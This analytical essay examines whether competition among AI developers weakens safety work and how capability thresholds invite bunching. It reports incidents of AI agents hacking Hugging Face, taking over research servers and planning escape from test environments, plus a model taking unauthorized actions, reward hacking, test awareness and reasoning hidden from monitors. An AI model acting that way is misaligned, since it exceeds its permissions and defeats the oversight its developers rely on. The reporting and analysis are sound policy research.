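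In Gan's model, each developer races harder as the number of developers rises from two to three to four. This result assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds danger of its own, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

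They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them once the chance of doom is counted. Below that number, the expected value is positive. This goes further than *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which described a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The LessWrong post relies on the same reasoning for a company whose rival is already building.

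Competition may help explain why some AI executives warn of extinction and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Other possible explanations are that an executive believes their own company is more careful than the rest, or that warnings make the product sound powerful.

A government would not necessarily reduce the risk of doom by limiting firms' resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but that their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster.

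Their model gives more reason for hope about unilateral restraint than Gan's does. If one firm can convincingly commit to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. The commitment has to be convincing because a rival that doubts it has no reason to respond. Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one developer holds back a great deal, but that most of the danger remains.

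### When competition does not reduce safety

A firm gains from racing only if launching first is worth more than the risk it brings. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out when this is true for two firms that can each launch a risky product now or test it first and launch later. If only one firm launches now, it keeps a larger share of the market afterward.

In the simplest version, testing is perfect and an early launch loses money on average because the product may be unsafe. Suppose the expected loss is 10 for a firm that launches alone and 5 for each firm if they launch together and split the market. If launching early brings a later advantage worth 12, each firm will rush whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage is worth 7, a firm will rush only if it expects its rival to, as in a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call this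 a race driven by "fear of missing out." If the advantage is worth 3, both firms wait, and competition does no harm.

Competition can also make firms launch later than would maximize their joint profits. When their products are likely to share the same flaws and their own tests are poor, each firm may hold back to learn from the other's launch. If the risk is higher still, both wait whether they compete or coordinate. When testing is good, the similarity of today's AI models instead gives a firm more reason to launch first, because if its own product is safe, its rival's probably is too, and it can expect serious competition later.

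These results depend on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

Competition can improve safety when the risk is everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build their services on one supplier's language model. These could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each mistake loses the agency money or hurts its reputation, so an agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. Gan's developers hurry because they want to take business from rivals, but here the same motive makes firms more careful.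 The supplier may still invest too little, because the agencies do not pay it for the full benefit of a safer model.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which matters because frontier developers face those risks as well as the ones Tsoy covers. A business customer can notice bad advice and switch suppliers, but it can't tell that a developer has lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2%. It would also get most of the benefit of that reduction even if it bought from a rival. Competition could therefore make a company's chatbot more reliable while making the company less careful about dangers its customers don't see.

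## Has competition actually weakened safety work at AI companies?

Economic models can explain why a developer might cut safety work to keep up with its rivals, but they can't show that any company has done it. The evidence about real companies comes mostly from journalists and from employees who have resigned. It makes a fairly strong case that OpenAI has sometimes hurried its safety work, and a weaker case that competition was the reason.

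### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it was less thorough than before, at a time when the company was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

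Both accounts could be true. A computer can finish in an hour some tests that used to take people a week, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of care. But people need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and automation helps less with that. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that testers caught before release.

A similar complaint had surfaced in 2024, when The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week. OpenAI told The Verge, in a statement reproduced by techyes, that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," but that doesn't show whether a week was enough. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that Google's schedule influenced the launch date, although companies also choose launch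 dates for publicity.

In a milder case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If it had, the delay kept outsiders from checking the tests but did not weaken them.

The most serious allegation concerns how OpenAI trained the agents that hacked Hugging Face in summer 2026. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* carries a Financial Times report in which more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" in a race with Anthropic to build the best cybersecurity capabilities. Some added that OpenAI had been warned this could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. According to the computer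 scientist Cal Newport, discussing the same report, the warning followed early tests in which the safeguards failed to block plans for getting around the limits of the test environment.

If this account is right, the tests worked and OpenAI went ahead anyway. It is also the clearest case in which insiders name both the rival and the capability the company was chasing. However, the sources are anonymous and all spoke to one newspaper.

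The newsletter Obsolete reports that a swarm of agents later took over an entire cluster of OpenAI's research servers, and that OpenAI did not let investigators look into it. OpenAI had by then fallen behind Anthropic, and according to Obsolete the timing is probably not a coincidence. But OpenAI's models were also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent can do more damage even if its developer is as careful as before. Anthropic also had incidents while it was ahead. Nolan (2026) reports two in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

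The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. That would point to pressure from investors, who may care about rivals but also care about costs.

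The other report is about computing power. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. The team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to New Yorker reporting that Tech Brew summarizes. Competition may not explain the shortfall, since a company without rivals might also have given scarce chips to paying customers first.

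### What Coxon and Robinson alleged

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. By Coxon's account, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

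In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the pressure continued. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His testimony is good evidence that people at Anthropic feel they are in a race, but not that the race had already led them to skip a safeguard.

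He had little to gain financially, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have missed things.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. This was a personal statement, and it does not establish whether competition had changed how Anthropic does its safety work.

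David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

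Robinson objected above all to OpenAI's policy of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," which grow as the systems become more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. Robinson was well placed to see how much time each launch allowed for safety work, but his account is better evidence that OpenAI moved fast than that competition was the reason. A company can also rush launches because of impatient investors or its own ambition, and learning from mistakes after release was OpenAI's stated method.

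Departures are a biased sample of employees' views, because people who think their company is careful enough rarely resign in public. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at frontier developers since 2023, which is few for companies with thousands of employees. But some people who stayed have raised concerns similar to those of people who left. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

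### People in a simulated race

Unlike journalists, experimenters can observe every choice in a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each person played a company competing against one other player. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5.

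Unsafe development also earned more immediately: 2.4 units against a rival who chose safe and 2 against one who chose unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who chose the unsafe option half the time therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

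The rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. This is the deadlock described earlier, in which nobody wants mutual restraint. At 60% and 90%, the game becomes a stag hunt for players who stick to one choice, because each does best by matching the other and both do far better if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

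After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the players did not. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is hard to interpret because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

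The rival's last move had the clearest influence on a player's choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe, a 50% chance of choosing unsafe next would rise to about 65% if the rival had just chosen unsafe instead of safe.

The effect in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a round in which a player chose unsafe and the rival chose safe, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often. Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

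The rules may also have caused part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind had little to lose by taking risks. A real company that lags has no such protection if its AI escapes.

Most importantly for this question, Domingos and Han varied the danger but gave every participant a rival, so they could not compare people who were racing with people who were developing alone. Their results are better evidence that people match a competitor's risk-taking than that competition makes them take more risks in the first place. Even the matching is only an association, because each choice also depends on what happened earlier in the race.

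### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
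| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than any single model did, and the averages hide this bigger difference. A computer program sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns. People's play included all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model nearly always chose the unsafe option when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the best strategy under the earnings table for two players who trust each other. Playing against a copy of itself may have made that easier.

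When the instructions told the models to play a company executive who was very fond of risk instead of very cautious, their share of unsafe choices also rose, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. Among people, the attitudes to risk that researchers measured before the race barely predicted their choices.

Being behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in the lead. This also happens in the human game, where it could hide part of any effect of falling behind.

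It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues ran the full check only on this one. If a model can't work out how its moves change the race, its unsafe choices may be arithmetic mistakes rather than reactions to a rival.

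A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of how a company's managers would behave. The choices would be more directly relevant if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do. In that case, which model a company used and how it worded the instructions could affect the decision more than the company's position in the race.

### Pauses and delays

Companies have also slowed down while rivals were close. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Time that "Getting AI safety right is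 more important than any company's momentum."

That autumn OpenAI delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), and in November Anthropic put off a training run.

These decisions show that competition does not always override safety, since a delay at this stage can lose a company customers and a place at the top of the rankings. But the summer pauses came after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on as normal would have harmed the companies too. Both companies were also in trouble at about the same time, so neither left its closest rival free to pull ahead.

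The pauses were also partial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, in early September, only weeks after it paused some training. A company can slow one project while hurrying another. A long delay that no incident had forced, when a competitor was about to launch, would be stronger evidence against racing.

### The race to the top

Amodei goes further and claims competition can raise safety standards through a "race to the top" for recruits and customers. He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission.

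The argument is most detailed about recruits. Amodei says that rivals take more interest in a practice "almost without fail" once a few candidates have named it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

Recruits might have more influence than customers because an AI researcher choosing between employers has a better chance than a chatbot customer of judging how well a developer guards against catastrophe. A handful of frontier developers also compete for the same scarce researchers, so losing a few hurts a developer.

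The evidence is weak, however, because a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it, and new hires may tell their chief executive what he hopes to hear.

Safety frameworks show how hard it is to tell why a practice spread. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments may have contributed as much to this apparent race to the top as competition for recruits did. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and at a second summit, in Seoul the following May, many companies promised to write frameworks.

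Anthropic could allow a better test by publishing a dated list of the practices that new hires named and the companies they turned down. If Amodei is right, those companies should have adopted the practices sooner than companies that lost nobody to Anthropic. Practices that recruits rarely hear about, such as the details of how a company guards its models against theft, should have spread more slowly.

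The difficulty of each practice matters too. A company losing recruits might agree to publish a document but not to delay a launch by two months. If only the easy practices spread, companies could copy each other's safety policies and still race to release models.

Losing respected safety staff can give a company a reason to change, just as refused job offers can. But Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. If the people who care most about safety do that, fewer of them will be left to reward the more careful companies by joining.

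### The company without rivals

It is hard to tell whether competition has weakened safety work, because nobody can observe the same company with and without competitors. Between 2023 and 2026 competition became fiercer, but models also became more capable, testing became more automated, and OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. Any of these changes could have altered how long the companies tested their models. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because they differ in their leaders, products and attitudes to risk as well as in how close their rivals are.

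The Financial Times reports come closest to showing that competition weakened safety work, because their sources linked particular decisions to competitive pressure. But insiders can be wrong about why their managers made a decision, and so can the managers themselves. Researchers can't control how much competition real companies face, but they could do so in a laboratory by having some participants develop alone and others compete, or by varying the prize for coming first. That would show whether competition changes people's choices, though not how large the effect is in a real company.

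The best real-world evidence may come from how a company responds when a rival unexpectedly announces a launch. If the company cut testing of its next model from a planned six weeks to two in the days after the announcement, that would be strong evidence of racing. The evidence would be stronger still if this happened several times and the company kept to its testing plans when no rival was about to launch.

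Outsiders rarely see a company's testing plans. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to have employee-like access, and they might be able to record how long each test was supposed to take. They would need to do so before a rival's announcement, because a company that has shortened its tests can say afterward that it found a more efficient way to run them.

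## Can a capability threshold make developers race to just below it?

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer should add safeguards or halt. The developer has other options, though:

- It can stop just below the threshold, where it owes nothing extra.
- It can hurry to get there before its rivals, or before the rule takes effect.
- It can measure the model in a way that makes it appear to be below the threshold.
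- It can shift effort to something the threshold does not measure.

Even without rivals, a company might stop just below a threshold, skew its measurements or shift its effort elsewhere to save money. Competition adds another reason, because customers may not wait while a company builds safeguards that a rival has skipped.

### Stopping at the line

Suppose a company chooses its model's capability, *x*, and earns a profit of *ax* − *x*²/2, where *a* reflects how much its customers value capability. Without any rule, it maximizes profit at *x* = *a*, earning *a*²/2. A regulator then sets a threshold at *x* = 8 and requires safeguards costing 5 for any model above it.

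A company with *a* = 10 would have built a model at 10 and earned 50. If it still builds at 10, the safeguards reduce its profit to 45. If it stops at 8, it earns 80 − 32 = 48, so it stops there. A company with *a* = 12 earns 64 by stopping at 8 and 72 − 5 = 67 by crossing the threshold, so it crosses.

A company that stops at 8 loses (*a* − 8)²/2 in profit, which is less than 5 whenever *a* is below about 11.2. Every company with *a* between 8 and 11.2 therefore builds a model at exactly 8, and nobody builds one in between. Economists call the cluster below the line bunching, and they look for both the cluster and the gap above it in data on taxes and regulation.

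Bunching is harmless if models become dangerous only above 8. But suppose that danger rises steadily with capability, so that a model without safeguards has a danger of *x*, and that safeguards remove three-quarters of it. For the company with *a* = 10, the threshold then lowers the model's danger from 10 to 8. If the company had crossed the threshold and added safeguards, the danger would have been 2.5.

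Cheaper safeguards would reduce bunching, but less than proportionally. If they cost 0.05 instead of 5, companies with *a* between 8 and 8.3 would still stop at the threshold. The cost would be a hundredth of what it was, but the range would still be a tenth as wide. A company loses very little by stopping slightly short of its best choice, so even a small safeguard cost can make stopping worthwhile.

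### The reward for arriving first

The example does not account for time. A ceiling limits how capable a model may be, but developers can still compete to reach it first.

Suppose two companies intend to stop at 8. Having the only model at that level is worth 10 a month, and sharing the market is worth 4 a month to each. If only one company skips three months of testing, it has the only model at that level for three months, which is worth 18 more than sharing the market for that time. If both skip the tests, neither gets a lead, and both models are less safe.

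The ceiling does make a lead less valuable, because a leader that reaches it can't pull further ahead while its rival catches up. If customers switch easily, the leader benefits only for those three months. If they sign long contracts or build their software around the first good model, the prize is nearly as large as it would be without the ceiling, and so is the contest effect.

### Cruisers, bombs and chips

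The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 that no new cruiser would exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but they set no limit on the number of cruisers. Most existing cruisers were well under 10,000 tons, but all five navies were soon building ships at or near the limit, because a navy with smaller cruisers risked meeting bigger ones at sea. Some ships exceeded the limit, including Italy's Zara class, which was more than 1,000 tons over.

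A second treaty in 1930 restricted the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns. Japan then built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a declared displacement of 8,500 tons, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after it left the treaty system. The 1922 treaty worked much better for battleships. It capped each navy's total battleship tonnage as well as the size of each ship, and the signatories scrapped or canceled dozens of battleships.

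Nuclear weapons developers hurried to test large bombs before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1974, and it barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. In the first three months of 1976, the United States set off several bombs in Nevada whose yields it officially put at more than 200 kilotons.

Both countries later tested close to the limit and argued about the measurements. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists replied that the American estimates were too high, because the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than Nevada's. The treaty also limited tests rather than weapons, and the United States later deployed the W88 warhead, with an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, without testing it at full power.

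The closest precedent for AI models is Nvidia's response to limits on chip exports. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, and within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400.

The government dropped the connection test a year later and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits, which began at 2,400. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the restricted H100 but reads its memory faster. Faster memory is useful for running large models, and the rule did not count it. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 too.

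These cases show that bunching happens, but not how often, because a threshold that nobody bunched below is less likely to become a well-known example. They also involve quantities that engineers could control precisely, as when a naval architect aims for 9,990 tons. An AI developer can't easily aim for a model that falls just short of giving "significant" help with a biological weapon, although it can choose almost exactly how much compute to use.

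### Have models bunched below the legal lines?

If AI developers do bunch just below a threshold, training compute is a likely place for it. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, as did the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The European threshold has clearly not stopped developers from building models above it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. That doesn't rule out some bunching just below the threshold among smaller developers, for whom compliance takes a larger share of the budget.

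The American threshold looked more suspicious in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

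This is weak evidence of bunching. Anthropic said that in many cases it had used considerably less than 10²⁶, whereas a company dodging the rule would want to stay just below it. The disclosure covers only most models, and a reply in the same forum thread suggests that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently.

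SB 53 gives large companies little reason to stay below its threshold. It mainly requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue.

Developers also have ordinary technical reasons for smaller training runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining to reinforcement learning on top of existing models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says companies are investing heavily in algorithmic efficiency, spending much of their compute on experiments to find the best way to train.

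A proper test would compare the training compute of many models before and after each law, to see whether unusually many fall just below the threshold and few fall just above it. Outsiders cannot run this test because the leading developers generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

Even if developers don't bunch just below it, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses powerful models. McCandlish said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. It would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

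### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI suggested drawing the line partly by how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss that Pachocki wanted to use for common limits.

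Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large dataset. He therefore sees how well a model predicts as a measure of general ability. It covers many skills in a single number, and it can still distinguish between models when they answer nearly everything on ordinary benchmarks correctly. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it might help them anticipate abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

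OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own scores to start the discussion, but they also showed competitors where the company stood. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, including 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased November model. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

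Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continued from the November model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

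Pachocki's example of a milestone that would let developers cross a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such a condition could redirect the race, since a company eager to cross the limit would have to invest in monitoring. The company would also have a reason to declare the new monitor good enough as early as possible.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argued that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules, and said that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost" for OpenAI. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much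 smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool. But to show how much a limit on loss would miss, he compared it with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

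| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which turned a base model about as good as GPT-4o's into one that could reason through hard problems.

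Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the companies measure loss on different data, so 0.279 and 0.904 are not comparable, and that Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way. Neither limitation affects the main point, which rests on comparisons within each company. Epoch AI's public index also gives o1 and o3 similar scores, 142.7 and 147.1.

Other evidence supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little in loss. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

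Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on how well models predict text, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models that predicted equally well, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. If the same held at the leading companies, a 10-point gain would take about 17 months under a cap instead of nine. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the original speed. A real cap might slow progress less, because companies would move staff and chips into whatever it left unrestricted.

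Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to game. A company could change how it winds down pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy loss, so this would hardly hurt the company. To look worse on a test of finished models, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is.

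Even honest companies would have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 400 tokens and the other into 500. Their losses per token are 0.50 and 0.40, so the second seems closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim considers pretraining perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score.

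The most worrying objection is that a limit on loss could make models less safe. Companies would have a reason to train smaller base models and then apply heavy reinforcement learning, or even to slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

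Kaplan offered some early evidence from four models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

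There is also an opposing risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the monitoring models to become stronger too. How these risks compare is still a judgment call that four audit scores don't settle.

### Better lines

Thresholds can still be worth having despite this risk. A threshold lets a company decide what it will do well before a launch, when the pressure is lower. It also spares small developers from rules meant for the frontier. If the race is a stag hunt, a shared threshold can give each company the assurance it needs to hold back, provided that it can see the others doing so. Even if developers build models just below the threshold, those models may be less dangerous than the ones they would have built without it.

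Several measures together are harder to avoid than one. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capability, their ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule with a loss limit of 0.89 and an AECI limit of 140 would have caught GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 if crossing either limit triggered the obligations, but would have caught none of them if a model had to cross both.

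A safety margin puts the threshold well below the point of serious danger. This leaves room for measurement errors, and it can also change which companies stop just below the threshold. If the threshold in the earlier example were at 6 instead of 8, the company with *a* = 10 would earn 42 by stopping and 45 by crossing. It would therefore cross and pay for the safeguards, which would lower its danger from 8 to 2.5. Anthropic's request for a 10²⁵ threshold follows similar logic, since giving up nine-tenths of the compute is a large sacrifice to avoid paperwork. But a lower threshold also covers companies whose models pose little risk.

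Obligations can also rise gradually with capability. If safeguards cost 1 for each unit of capability above 8, the company with *a* = 10 would build a model at 9, and only companies with *a* between 8 and 9 would stop at 8. Part of this improvement comes from lighter obligations, because a company would not pay the full cost of 5 until its model reached 13. Some safeguards also can't be introduced in part, because a half-built defense against theft may not stop anyone.

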